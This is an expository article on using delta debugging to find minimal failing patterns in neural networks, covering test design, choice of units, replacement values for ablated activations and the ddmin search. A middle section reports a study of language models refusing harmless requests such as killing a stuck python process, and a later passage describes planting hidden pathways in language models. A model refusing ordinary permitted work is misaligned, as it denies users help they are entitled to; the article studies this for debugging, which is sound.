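# Minimal failing patterns in neural networks: locating faults by shrinking inputs and activations

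## What a minimal failing pattern is and what it is for

A minimal failing pattern is what remains of a failing case after a search has removed pieces until removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. The case may be the input to a neural network, such as a sentence or a photograph, or the intermediate numbers the network computes. Engineers look for these patterns because a failing case usually contains far more than the failure depends on. The technique comes from ordinary software, where it is called delta debugging, and its best-known example is a crash in a web browser.

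### A web page that crashed a browser

In early 2000, a user of the open-source browser Mozilla reported that it crashed when he printed the search form of Mozilla's own bug database. The page had 896 lines of HTML, or 39,094 characters. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a program that deleted parts of the page, made the browser print the rest, and kept any smaller version that still caused the crash. After 57 runs, only one line was left, which opened a selection list. The program then deleted characters from that line until only the tag `<SELECT>` remained.

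In 82 runs, the same program also reduced the user's 95 recorded mouse and keyboard actions to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. These runs and the 57 on the page's lines took a total of 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC. Hildebrandt and Zeller first described the case in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000), where they say in a footnote that they did the last step, from the line to the tag, by hand.

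In July 1999, Mozilla's bug database held more than 370 open reports that nobody had yet simplified. The project appealed for volunteers, offering an invitation to the launch party for simplifying five bugs and a T-shirt signed by the engineers for simplifying twenty. A bug report has to be specific enough for an engineer to recreate the crash, but Hildebrandt and Zeller point out that the test case should be as simple as possible, because a simple one also covers other reports that differ from it only in irrelevant detail.

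Andreas Zeller had introduced delta debugging a year earlier, applying it to changes in program code rather than to inputs. A new release of the debugger GDB, with 178,000 changed lines, no longer worked with his graphical front end. In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999), Zeller treated the changes as pieces that could be applied or left out, and his prototype traced the failure to one change within a few hours. The "deltas" are the differences between a version that works and one that does not. He also allowed for interference, where two changes are harmless separately but cause a failure together.

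### What a neural network has in place of lines of code

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants come from training. Its *input* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or codes for the words of a sentence. A *neuron* multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* on that input. Because weights stay fixed after training, only the activations change from one input to the next. A *layer* is a group of neurons at the same stage of the calculation. The next layer takes in their activations, and the last layer produces the answer. In many image networks, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a grid of activations called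 a *feature map*.

When Mozilla crashed, a programmer could find the faulty statement in its code and correct it. The code that runs a neural network has no such statement. It consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and it carries out the same ones whether the answer is right or wrong. An engineer who stepped through it during a failure would see every line execute correctly. The network's behaviour is determined by its weights, which nobody wrote. Training adjusted them little by little over many examples, and a single weight usually contributes to a great many answers, good and bad. The training program may well contain faulty lines, but it finished running before the failure occurred.

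Delta debugging carries over to neural networks because it does not need a line of code to point at. It needs a failing case, a way to split the case into pieces, and a test to run on what is left. For a network, the pieces can be words, image patches, or internal activations. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) splits the last stage of image classifiers into feature maps or patches and deletes one by setting its activations to zero. It uses the search to explain predictions in general, so it preserves the predicted class, whether right or wrong. If the class is wrong and the test checks for that same wrong class, the result is a minimal failing pattern.

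### The basic terms, on a toy failure

Suppose a mail filter consists of one neuron. For each word, it receives a 1 if the word occurs in the message and a 0 if not. It marks a message as spam when the weighted sum of these inputs is greater than 1. A colleague writes, "Urgent: the March invoice is missing a page." The words "urgent" and "invoice" each have a weight of 0.6, and the other words in the message have a weight of zero. The sum is 1.2, so the filter marks the message as spam.

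That is a *failure*, an output that a stated test rejects on a given input. Here the test rejects any output that marks honest mail as spam. The eight words are the *units*, the smallest pieces the search may keep or remove. The *test function* labels each shortened message "fail" if the filter still marks it as spam, "pass" if it no longer does, and "unresolved" if the result supports neither label.

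A *sufficient set* is a set of units that still produces the failure when all other units are removed. "Urgent" and "invoice" form one, since their weights alone add up to 1.2. Any selection that contains both words is also sufficient, including the full message. This covers 64 of the 256 possible selections from eight words. A sufficient set is *1-minimal* if removing any single unit makes the failure disappear. Of the 64, only the pair itself is 1-minimal, and it is the minimal failing pattern.

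A *repair set* is a set of units whose removal or replacement turns the failing case into a passing one. In this example, the failure needs both "urgent" and "invoice". Removing either word lowers the sum to 0.6, so each word is a repair set by itself.

These two notions are easy to confuse, even for people who work with them. Khadka and colleagues define sufficiency much as above, but their background section describes delta debugging as a search for the smallest set of components whose removal prevents the failure. On the toy message, that search would return a single word, whereas delta debugging in its minimising form returns both words. Someone who sees only "invoice" will wrongly suppose that this word alone triggers the filter.

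### 1-minimal and smallest

A 1-minimal set need not be the smallest set that fails. Suppose the message reads "Urgent: the March invoice for the prize is missing a page", and "prize" has a weight of 1.1, enough to count as spam by itself. There are then two 1-minimal sets, the old pair and the single word "prize". A search returns one of them, depending on the order in which it tries deletions. The message is also harder to repair. Removing "prize" alone leaves a total weight of 1.2, and removing "urgent" alone leaves 1.7, so both versions still count as spam. The message gets through only if "prize" and one of the other two cues are removed.

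The Mozilla page had the same property. It contained several SELECT tags, and the search reported only one. Zeller and Hildebrandt accepted this and advised fixing the first fault, rerunning the test, and searching again if the failure persists. That is sensible for a browser, but the second round takes more work with a neural network because a fix may require retraining.

The second difference between 1-minimal and minimal in the everyday sense is that 1-minimality only covers removing one unit at a time, so a pair of units that could be removed together may remain. For example, deleting one of a pair of brackets from program code stops it from parsing, which leaves the test unresolved, but the failure might persist if both are deleted. Zeller and Hildebrandt accept the weaker guarantee because stronger ones require too many tests. A search that relies only on the test has to try every subset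 to be certain of finding the smallest failing set, and the number of subsets doubles with each added unit. Eight words have 256 subsets, but a page of 39,094 characters has far too many to try.

### A failing case and a difference

Delta debugging can also search for the smallest difference between a case that fails and a case that passes, rather than the smallest case that fails. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the 2002 article, compares the two approaches on the line from the Mozilla page. Cutting the line down to `<SELECT>` took 26 tests, while finding a minimal difference, the opening bracket `<`, took seven. The browser printed a mangled remainder of the line without trouble but crashed on the same text with `<` in front of it.

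In the toy filter, "Urgent: the March is missing a page" passes, and adding "invoice" makes it fail, so the smallest difference is one word. The other cue is still in the text that both versions share, where a reader may overlook it. Zeller concedes that the programmer must keep this shared context in mind, whereas a minimal failing case has had its context cut down too.

Another of his examples shows how much the context can matter. The Unix tool flex crashed on long files of random characters. When the test also required the crash to occur at the same place in the program, finding a minimal failing case took more than 34,000 tests, while finding a minimal difference took at most 51. The difference was a single character, added to about 7,800 others. But flex crashed because the text overran a memory buffer, so the explanation is the length of the text both cases share, not the character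 that differs.

### Trigger and fault

The `<SELECT>` tag is the *trigger*, the part of the input that sets off the failure, although it is ordinary HTML and nothing is wrong with a page that contains it. The *fault* is the part of the model, its data or its training program that, if corrected, would remove the failure and others like it. In a conventional program, the fault is the defective code. Zeller and Hildebrandt compare their method to repeating a fatal test flight with less and less on board. The seats and the coffee machine prove irrelevant. The test pilot, wings, fuel, engines and runway are among the things that remain, because the crash cannot happen without them, but none of them has to be defective.

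Their study of the C compiler GCC reached the same limit. The search cut a 755-character program that crashed the compiler down to 77 characters, and a further search found two compiler options, either of which prevented the crash. Even with the shorter program and these options, they could not locate the code in the compiler that caused the crash.

Sometimes the reduced case does not even contain what triggered the original failure. Zeller's draft describes a hypothetical program that fails on any unclosed HTML tag. In the input `<A></A><B>`, the failure comes from `<B>`. A search may split the input after `<A>`, find that `<A>` alone fails, and report it, although the closing tag made `<A>` harmless in the original input.

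Work on language models, the networks behind chat assistants, has adopted the method but blurred the distinction between a trigger and a fault. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that refuse harmless requests. In one example, the model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", which a programmer might ask about a stuck program. Delta debugging reduced the question to the word "kill". They call this step "fault localization", but the word is a trigger. The fault is whatever in the model or its training links that word to danger in a sentence about software. Their repair replaces "kill" with "terminate" in the question, and the model then answers. This leaves the model unchanged, so the question has to be rewritten again whenever someone asks it using "kill".

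A trigger is still useful. Zhou and colleagues had access only to the models' inputs and outputs, so they could not change the models, but they used the fragments they found to build about a thousand new harmless prompts per model and test for the same weakness in other settings. A short failing case is also quick to rerun after each attempted fix, and it gives an engineer a specific hypothesis to test. In the toy filter, the hypothesis would be that the training set contained too little honest mail with both words.

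### Three places to look

For an engineer who wants the fault itself, there are three places to look, and each family of methods reaches only some of them.

| Where to look | In the toy filter | Methods that reach it | What they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input cue that the model misuses | "Urgent" together with "invoice" | Shrinking inputs | The model's answers |
| The internal units that carry the error | The neuron that adds up the two weights | Shrinking activations; ranking neurons by a suspiciousness score | Access to activations |
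| The training program or data | Too few honest messages with both words | Tracing the training run | Training code, logs and data |

Delta debugging of conventional software similarly moved from inputs to internal program states, according to its project page at Saarland University. In 2002 Zeller compared the internal states of a failing and a passing run of GCC and narrowed the difference down to a chain of causes. The C program contained an addition of 1.0, which put an addition operator into the compiler's internal representation of the program. The operator led to a cycle in a tree structure, and the cycle crashed the compiler. In 2005 Holger Cleve and Zeller looked for the moments in a run when the cause of the failure shifts from one variable to another. By their evaluation, these moments located the defect twice as well as the best previous methods.

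The first of these moves has a close counterpart in neural networks, with activations in place of variables. The second is harder to apply. In a program, the moment when a variable becomes the cause can be traced to a statement that a programmer can rewrite. In a network, it can be traced to a multiplication by a trained weight, and a neuron that carries the error may have received it from an earlier layer. The training program also may not contain a mistake. If the toy filter learned from mail in which "urgent" and "invoice" nearly always meant spam, its training code could be flawless and its logs normal. The fault would be in the data, and the quickest way to find it might be to search the training mail for the two words left in the shrunken message.

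## Writing the pass-or-fail test and choosing what may be removed

Before searching for a minimal failing pattern, an engineer has to decide how to recognise the failure, which units to divide the case into, and what to replace a removed unit with. These choices stay fixed during the search, and different choices can produce different patterns from the same network and failing case.

### Four kinds of test

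The most common test compares the network's answer with a known correct one. If a classifier labels a photograph of a bus "tram", the test can count any answer other than "bus" as a failure, or only "tram". The first version becomes unreliable once the search has removed most of the photograph. The remainder may be a patch of red paint that nobody would call a bus, so almost any answer counts as a failure. Counting only "tram" reduces this risk. Both versions miss photographs that the network labels correctly for a bad reason, such as associating buses with bus lanes.

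For a language model that refuses harmless requests, the test has to detect refusals, and Zhou and colleagues use a second language model to do this. Detecting a refusal doesn't show whether it is warranted. The fragments they obtained from GPT-5 include "bomb-making" and "counterfeit documents", and refusing these phrases on their own is easier to defend than refusing the questions they came from. The original question may also be harmful. Zhou and colleagues took many of their prompts from OR-Bench, a public collection of supposedly harmless requests. They compared its filter with the judgement of three experts on 300 prompts and found that it had accepted 28% of the harmful ones as safe.

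When nobody knows the correct answer, a test can compare two inputs that should receive the same answer. Changing "March" to "April" in the invoice message should not change whether the toy filter marks it as spam. If it does, one of the two answers is wrong, and the engineer doesn't need to know which. This test of a broken invariance misses every error that the two inputs share, so a filter that wrongly marks both messages as spam passes. The search also has to make the same removals in both messages and keep the month, because without it the two texts would be identical.

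The last kind of test checks whether two systems disagree. Software engineers also use this test. *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024), for example, describes shrinking a program on which two analyses give different results. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into C. A translation fails on any input where its output differs from that of the original program compiled with GnuCOBOL. This compiler passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a standard suite, so it is a good reference. The test is weaker when it compares two neural networks trained on similar data. They may share an error, which the test would miss, and when they disagree, the test does not show which one is wrong.

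### When neither pass nor fail fits

Some shortened cases give no information about the failure. According to *Compiler Testing* (2018), a shortened C program must trigger the same compiler bug as the original and be free of undefined behaviour, meaning constructs for which the language prescribes no result. If a program contains such constructs, a strange result may not be the compiler's fault, so the right verdict is "unresolved".

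With a neural network, it is harder to tell when a case has become meaningless. A compiler rejects garbled text with an error message, but a classifier assigns a class even to a scrambled sentence or a black square. Whoever writes the test therefore has to define which cases count as unresolved. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026), for example, marks a case as unresolved when the model's output deviates from the expected one or does not recur on a repeat run. A rule for a classifier might cover near-ties between two classes, or a wrong class that did not appear in the original failure.

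The search procedure ddmin keeps a smaller case only if the verdict is "fail", so during the search "unresolved" has the same effect as "pass". The difference matters when interpreting the result. If removing a word from the final pattern gives "pass", the failure depends on that word, but if it gives "unresolved", the word may be there only because the rest is unreadable without it. Recording which verdict kept each unit is therefore useful. A search for the smallest difference between a failing and a passing case needs the distinction from the start, because otherwise a garbled case could be counted as a passing one.

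### Drifting to a different failure

A test that only reports whether something failed can let the search drift from the original failure to a different one. Entin and colleagues illustrate this with a program that crashes on the input "abc" and, in a separate branch, also crashes on "ab". The input "a" gives the expected output. Starting from "abc", delta debugging tries "ab", gets a crash, and returns "ab" as the minimal failing input, which doesn't trigger the bug in the "abc" branch. An engineer who fixes the "ab" branch and reruns the short input will see it pass, although "abc" still crashes.

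A test can prevent this by checking which kind of failure occurred, not just whether one did. In this example, it could record the branch in which the program crashed and label "ab" as unresolved because that crash came from another branch. The search would then keep all three characters. Entin and colleagues' system instead has the language model repair the translation using the full inputs first, and shrinks the inputs only in the last round. The bugs fixed in the early rounds are therefore gone before shrinking can hide them. A bug that survives those rounds can still be hidden by another, because the model works from the shortened inputs in the last round.

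A neural network has no crash location to record, so the closest equivalent is a specific error in its output, such as the same wrong class or the same mistranslated word. This check can miss a change of cause. In the toy mail filter, a message containing "urgent", "invoice" and "prize" counts as spam for two independent reasons, the pair "urgent" and "invoice" or the word "prize" alone. Both produce the same wrong answer on honest mail, so checking the answer can't reveal that the search has moved from the pair to "prize". Detecting that would require looking inside the network, for example to check that the neurons active in the original failure are still active. Zhou and colleagues had no such access, and they concede that the model may refuse a shortened prompt for a different reason than the original.

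A test can also be too specific. If it requires the classifier to be as confident in "tram" as it was on the full photograph, almost every removal will violate that requirement, and the search will return most of the photograph.

### When the same case gives different verdicts

Language models usually choose each word at random from a weighted list, so a model may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. If each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that a search of 40 tests gets every verdict right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

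Taking the majority of five runs for each verdict helps a great deal. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five runs are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The error rate per verdict falls to about 0.86%, and the chance of 40 correct verdicts rises to about 71%. This requires 200 runs instead of 40. Nine runs per verdict would raise the chance to about 96% but require 360 runs.

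This calculation assumes that errors are independent across the runs behind each verdict and across the 40 tests. If the judge misreads a certain phrasing every time, repeating the run will not help. The calculation also assumes the same error rate for every case. If the model refuses a particular shortened prompt in half of all runs, a majority vote is as random as a coin toss, however many runs it includes. The test then needs a stated threshold, such as refusal in at least eight runs out of ten.

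A wrong "fail" does more harm than a wrong "pass", because all later steps of the search then build on a case that does not fail, whereas a wrong "pass" only keeps some units that could have been dropped. It therefore makes sense to repeat mainly the tests that return "fail". Requiring two "fail" results in a row lowers the rate of wrong "fail" verdicts from 10% to 1%, but raises the rate of missed failures from 10% to 19%.

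Zhou and colleagues make the model always choose its most probable word during the search. This removes most of the randomness, but the resulting pattern applies to that setting, and users may run the model with a different one.

### Choosing the units

The choice of units limits how precise the answer can be. If the units are sentences, a search on the toy message "Urgent: the March invoice is missing a page" returns the whole message, because it is a single sentence. If they are words, the search returns "urgent" and "invoice". If they are characters, it starts with more than 40 units instead of eight and returns the same two words, because the filter does not recognise a word with a letter missing.

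Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so deleting one letter can change how the model splits up the whole word. Zhou and colleagues remove whole sentences first and start removing words only when a single sentence is left. This takes fewer tests and keeps the text readable for longer. But if a failure depends on two sentences together, the search never starts removing words.

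The same trade-off applies to images. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so searching over patches is far shorter. However, if the detail that matters lies where four patches meet, the pattern includes all four, along with any background they contain.

Inside a network, the unit can be a single neuron, a whole feature map, or a learned sparse feature. Researchers obtain sparse features by training a second network to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is one feature. People can often describe such a pattern more easily than a single neuron, which may respond to many unrelated things. But the rewritten activations only approximate the originals, so an engineer should check that the failure still occurs with them before removing anything.

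Work on *circuits*, selections of a network's components and connections that reproduce a behaviour without the rest, shows how much the level of detail matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They evaluated the circuits once with only the connections that the search had selected, and once with all outgoing connections of every component from which a selected connection started. The second, coarser evaluation gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. A set of components can therefore appear sufficient even when the connections that the search found between them are not.

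### Removing words and image patches

Deleting a word moves every later word forward, which can itself affect a language model's output because the model uses word position. To avoid this, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and blocks the model's access to the chosen tokens in its attention step, where each token draws on information from others. Another option is to replace the word with a special mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims that this removes the word's meaning while keeping the input similar to those the model was trained on.

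Earlier tests cast doubt on that claim. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that erasing the important words, replacing them with neutral tokens or blocking attention to them often produced inputs outside the normal range for an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma. Only texts in which another model had rewritten the words stayed within that range. But in a search for triggers, the new words may affect the outcome because they have meanings of their own.

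The mask token may work better in models trained with it. BERT, an older language model, was trained to guess words hidden behind such a token. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing words from the input to BERT and similar models. The mask token and blocked attention worked best. Setting a word's numerical code to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token on a sentiment task.

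Blanking parts of an image can push a classifier's answer towards a particular class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They call this *missingness bias* and measure it by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after blanking. If p is a class's share of predictions before blanking and q is its share afterwards, the bias is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all classes, which is zero if the shares stay the same. If the classifier labels half of the full scans healthy but 90% of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

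This bias can distort a search. Suppose the classifier labels a tumour "healthy". Blanking patches also pushes it towards "healthy", so the failure survives almost any removal, and the search may strip the scan down to a few patches that have nothing to do with the original error. If the classifier instead labels a healthy scan "tumour", the failure disappears too early and the search keeps patches it could have dropped. A simple precaution is to blank the entire input before starting. If the test still returns "fail", the engineer needs a different replacement.

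Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias with a linear correction to the classifier's output scores, fitted so that the answers on partly blanked inputs match those on the full inputs. The correction takes little compute and needs no access to the network's interior. Its drawback for debugging is that the search tests the classifier and the correction together, and the correction is fitted to restore the original answer even when the blanked part contained the evidence for it.

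Another option is to leave patches out. A convolutional network slides its weights across the whole picture, so it has to process something at every position. A *vision transformer* represents each patch by its own list of numbers and can run with some of the lists missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) argues that dropping patches avoids missingness bias. Using a vision transformer is not enough to avoid the bias, since the tumour classifier was one too, but Sridhar and colleagues had blacked out its patches instead of dropping them.

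### Is zero a neutral value for activations?

In most networks, removing an activation means replacing it with another number, because the next layer needs a value in that position. Khadka and colleagues delete feature maps by setting them to zero. Zero is a common value in normal use for the many neurons that turn every negative sum into zero, but not for all units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

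The usual alternative to replacing an activation with zero is to replace it with the unit's average over a set of ordinary inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an activation into its average and the current input's deviation from that average. Suppose a unit averages 5, normally stays between 4 and 6, and has the value 5.5 on the failing input. Replacing 5.5 with 5 removes only the deviation of 0.5, which is specific to this input. Replacing it with zero also removes the average, and gives the next layer a value that doesn't occur in normal use.

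*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) directly tests the claim that zero is neutral. Some vision transformers have *registers*, extra lists of numbers that do not belong to any patch. Parodi and colleagues replaced the activations of all four registers after every layer with zeros, averages over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers of other images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

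| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Average | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Registers of other images | 67.8 | 62.0 |

Replacing the registers' values with zero made the registers look indispensable, but the other replacements hardly changed the result. On these tasks, the networks needed plausible values in the registers but not the values for the particular image. A search that used zero could therefore keep the registers in a minimal pattern, even though a search that used the average could drop them.

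Replacing a token with its average can still reveal that the network depends on it. When Parodi and colleagues did this to the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as when they replaced it with zero. Zeroing can also have little effect. In the smaller networks, zeroing four randomly chosen patches lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

For language models, the evidence is mixed on whether it matters if a removed part's output is replaced with zero or with its average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off five *attention heads*, components that pass information between tokens, in the model Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the average, a difference within the spread between repeats. Switching off five random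 heads lowered the score by about six points.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also found close agreement in some models. The accuracy losses from the two replacements had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The high correlations are weaker support for zero than they seem, because the averages in those models were within about a ten-thousandth of zero, which made the two replacements almost the same number. The paper also appears to use a single average over all units and layers, which can be close to zero even if many individual units are usually far from it.

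Setting units to zero can also make the wrong set look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept a selected group of heads, the circuit, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and set the others to zero. The circuit scored 63.95 for preserving the model's behaviour, while a comparison group labelled "near-zero" scored 69.90. Yet removing the comparison group did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests redundancy, or the removal of heads that normally interfere, as possible reasons.

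An engineer can guard against such results by retesting the final pattern with a second replacement value. Anyone who reports a pattern should also state the value used. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave this choice implicit, along with the measure of success and the inputs used to compute the average.

### Taking values from a passing run

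The search can replace a unit's activation with the one it had on a similar input that passed, rather than with an average. Researchers call this *activation patching*. The inserted value is one the network really produced, but inserting it adds evidence for the correct answer as well as removing information.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that setting a unit to zero and inserting its value from a passing run can give different results even in a very simple model. Suppose a network fails when the sum of two units' contributions is negative, and each contributes −0.5. Setting one to zero leaves a sum of −0.5, so the network still fails. If each unit contributes 0.75 in the passing run, inserting that value for one of them raises the sum to 0.25 and the failure disappears. Each unit is therefore a repair set by itself when its value from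 the passing run is inserted, but not when it is set to zero.

Combining values from two runs can also produce an abnormal state, even if each value is normal on its own, because the network may never produce those values together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions on activations take a network outside its natural states. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, and the expected answer appears for the wrong reason.

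Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such cases can be detected. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on all ordinary prompts in the experiment but could activate when an inserted value put later layers into an unusual state. They then switched the pathways off to see which correct answers had depended on them. The distance between an inserted value and the nearest normal activation did not reveal these cases. On a pronoun task, this measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

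A better method was to force the later neurons back into their normal ranges and check whether the answer stayed the same. When Liu and Chen applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The share was about 30% in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where they optimised the intervention while barring it from the directions that normally carry the answer. The method is unreliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal.

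The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are encouraging for interventions that copy a single value from a passing run. Delta debugging may be more vulnerable to hidden pathways, because it tries many combinations of units and keeps those that produce the target verdict. In the experiments with planted pathways, optimised interventions were especially likely to succeed through the hidden pathway.

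## Search procedures that shrink a failing case

Once an engineer has chosen the test, the units and the replacement value, a program can do the search. The standard procedure is ddmin, which Hildebrandt and Zeller used on the Mozilla crash. It first tries removing half of the case, and makes smaller cuts only when the larger ones make the failure disappear.

### ddmin step by step

ddmin needs a full case that fails and an empty case that passes. It keeps track of the current case and of a number of parts, n, which starts at 2.

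1. Split the current case into n parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part by itself. If one fails, it becomes the current case. Set n back to 2 and return to step 1.
3. Test each *complement*, which is the current case without one of its parts. If one fails, it becomes the current case. Lower n by one, but not below 2, and return to step 1.
4. If nothing failed and some parts still hold more than one unit, double n, up to the number of units left, and return to step 1.
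5. If nothing failed and every part is a single unit, stop and return the current case.

Lowering n by only one in step 3 keeps the parts the same size. If the search went back to halves after every small cut, it would have to work back down to small parts each time.

Suppose a case has eight units and fails whenever units 3 and 6 are both present. The table lists only new tests, because the program can look up the result for any set it has already tested.

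| Current case | n | New tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8} pass | Double n |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8} pass; {3,4,5,6,7,8} fails | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 8 | 3 | {3,4,7,8} passes; {3,4,5,6} fails | Drop 7 and 8 |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | None | Double n |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} and {4,5,6} pass; {3,5,6} fails | Drop 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | {3,6} fails | Drop 5 |
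| 3, 6 | 2 | None | Stop |

The search takes 16 tests. A program that did not store its verdicts would run 34.

### Why the result is 1-minimal, and what it costs

ddmin stops only when every part is a single unit and step 3 has found that removing any one of them loses the failure. That is the definition of 1-minimal. The argument assumes nothing about how the failure depends on the units, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a browser, provided that the same case always gets the same verdict.

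The search is fastest when a single unit causes the failure and every set containing that unit fails. One of the two halves then always fails, so each halving takes at most two tests. For N units, the search takes at most 2 log₂ N tests, which is 6 for eight units and 20 for 1,024.

In the worst case, every test is unresolved until the parts are single units, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2N, or about 4N, tests. After that, only the last complement fails in each round, so the search removes one unit per round and runs up to N² − N more tests. The total is N² + 3N tests, which is 88 for eight units and more than a million for 1,024.

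Real searches often shrink the input quickly at first, as in the best case, then slow to something closer to the worst case. Zeller reports that the first two tests on the program that crashed GCC cut it from 755 characters to 188, but removing another 111 characters took 731 more tests. With flex, 494 tests reduced a million random characters to 2,122, and the search then needed over 10,000 more tests to remove one further character. Confirming that a result is 1-minimal takes at least one test for each unit in it, so a large pattern needs many tests even if the search finds it quickly. If a slightly larger result is acceptable, the engineer should limit the number of tests.

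### Monotonicity

A failure is *monotone* if adding units to a failing set never makes it pass, which also means that every subset of a passing set passes. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists monotonicity as one of three core assumptions of delta debugging, along with the assumptions that a single set of units is responsible and that tests give clear verdicts. ddmin's guarantee holds without any of these assumptions, but monotonicity makes the search faster and the guarantee stronger.

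The search is faster because the program can infer that every subset of a passing set also passes. In the run above, {1,2,3,4} passed, so {1,2}, {3,4}, {3} and {4} must pass too. These inferences reduce the 16 tests to eight. The guarantee is stronger because a 1-minimal set then contains no smaller failing set. Removing any one unit from it leaves a passing set, and every smaller set inside it is a subset of one of those, so it must pass too.

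Neural networks violate the monotonicity assumption because they have negative weights. Suppose the toy mail filter gives "thanks" a weight of −0.5. "Urgent" and "invoice" together score 1.2 and count as spam, but adding "thanks" lowers the score to 0.7 and the message gets through. Removing parts of an input can also cause a new failure, as when blanking parts of a brain scan pushed a classifier towards "healthy". Ordinary programs are not always monotone either. The Debugging Book, Zeller's online textbook, demonstrates ddmin on a short function that fails when the first opening parenthesis comes before the first closing one. The function fails on "()" but passes on ")()", which contains "()".

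### A case where ddmin can return everything

Suppose a case has four units, and only the full set and {2} fail. Three neurons can produce this behaviour. The first adds its inputs with a weight of 1 for unit 2 and −1 for the others, so it is active only when unit 2 is present alone. The second counts the units present and subtracts 3, so it is active only when all four are present. The third adds the outputs of the first two, and the network gives the wrong answer when the sum is 1.

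ddmin tests {1,2}, {3,4} and {1}, which pass, and then {2}, which fails. It returns {2} after four tests.

The version of ddmin in The Debugging Book skips step 2 and tests only complements. On the earlier example with eight units, this takes 12 tests instead of 16. Here it tests {3,4} and {1,2}, then the four sets of three units. All six pass, so it stops and returns all four units, which is 1-minimal but doesn't help the engineer narrow down the fault. Inferring verdicts from monotonicity causes the same problem, because the program would wrongly conclude from {1,2} passing that {2} passes too.

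Testing the parts does not guarantee finding the small set, however. If the hidden failing set were {2,3} instead of {2}, the full version of ddmin would also return all four units, because its parts are {1,2}, {3,4} and the single units. It would find {2,3} only if those two units fell in the same half. Shuffling the units before splitting them gives this a one-in-three chance, so five independent shuffles would miss the pair about 13% of the time. The shuffle changes only how the search groups the units, so the network still reads the words of a sentence in their original order.

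If the reduced case is nearly as large as the original, it is worth searching again with the parts grouped differently before concluding that the failure depends on all of them.

### dd narrows the difference from both sides

The dd algorithm shrinks the failing case and also enlarges a passing one. The failing case always contains the passing one, and dd divides the difference between them into n parts, again starting with two.

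1. Add each part to the passing case. If the result fails, it is the new failing case.
2. Otherwise, take each part away from the failing case. If the result passes, it is the new passing case.
3. Otherwise, if adding a part to the passing case gave a pass, keep that larger passing case.
4. Otherwise, if taking a part away from the failing case left the failure in place, keep that smaller failing case.
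5. If every test was unresolved, double n. Stop when the parts are single units and none of these rules narrows the difference.

After step 1 or 2, n returns to 2, and after step 3 or 4 it falls by one.

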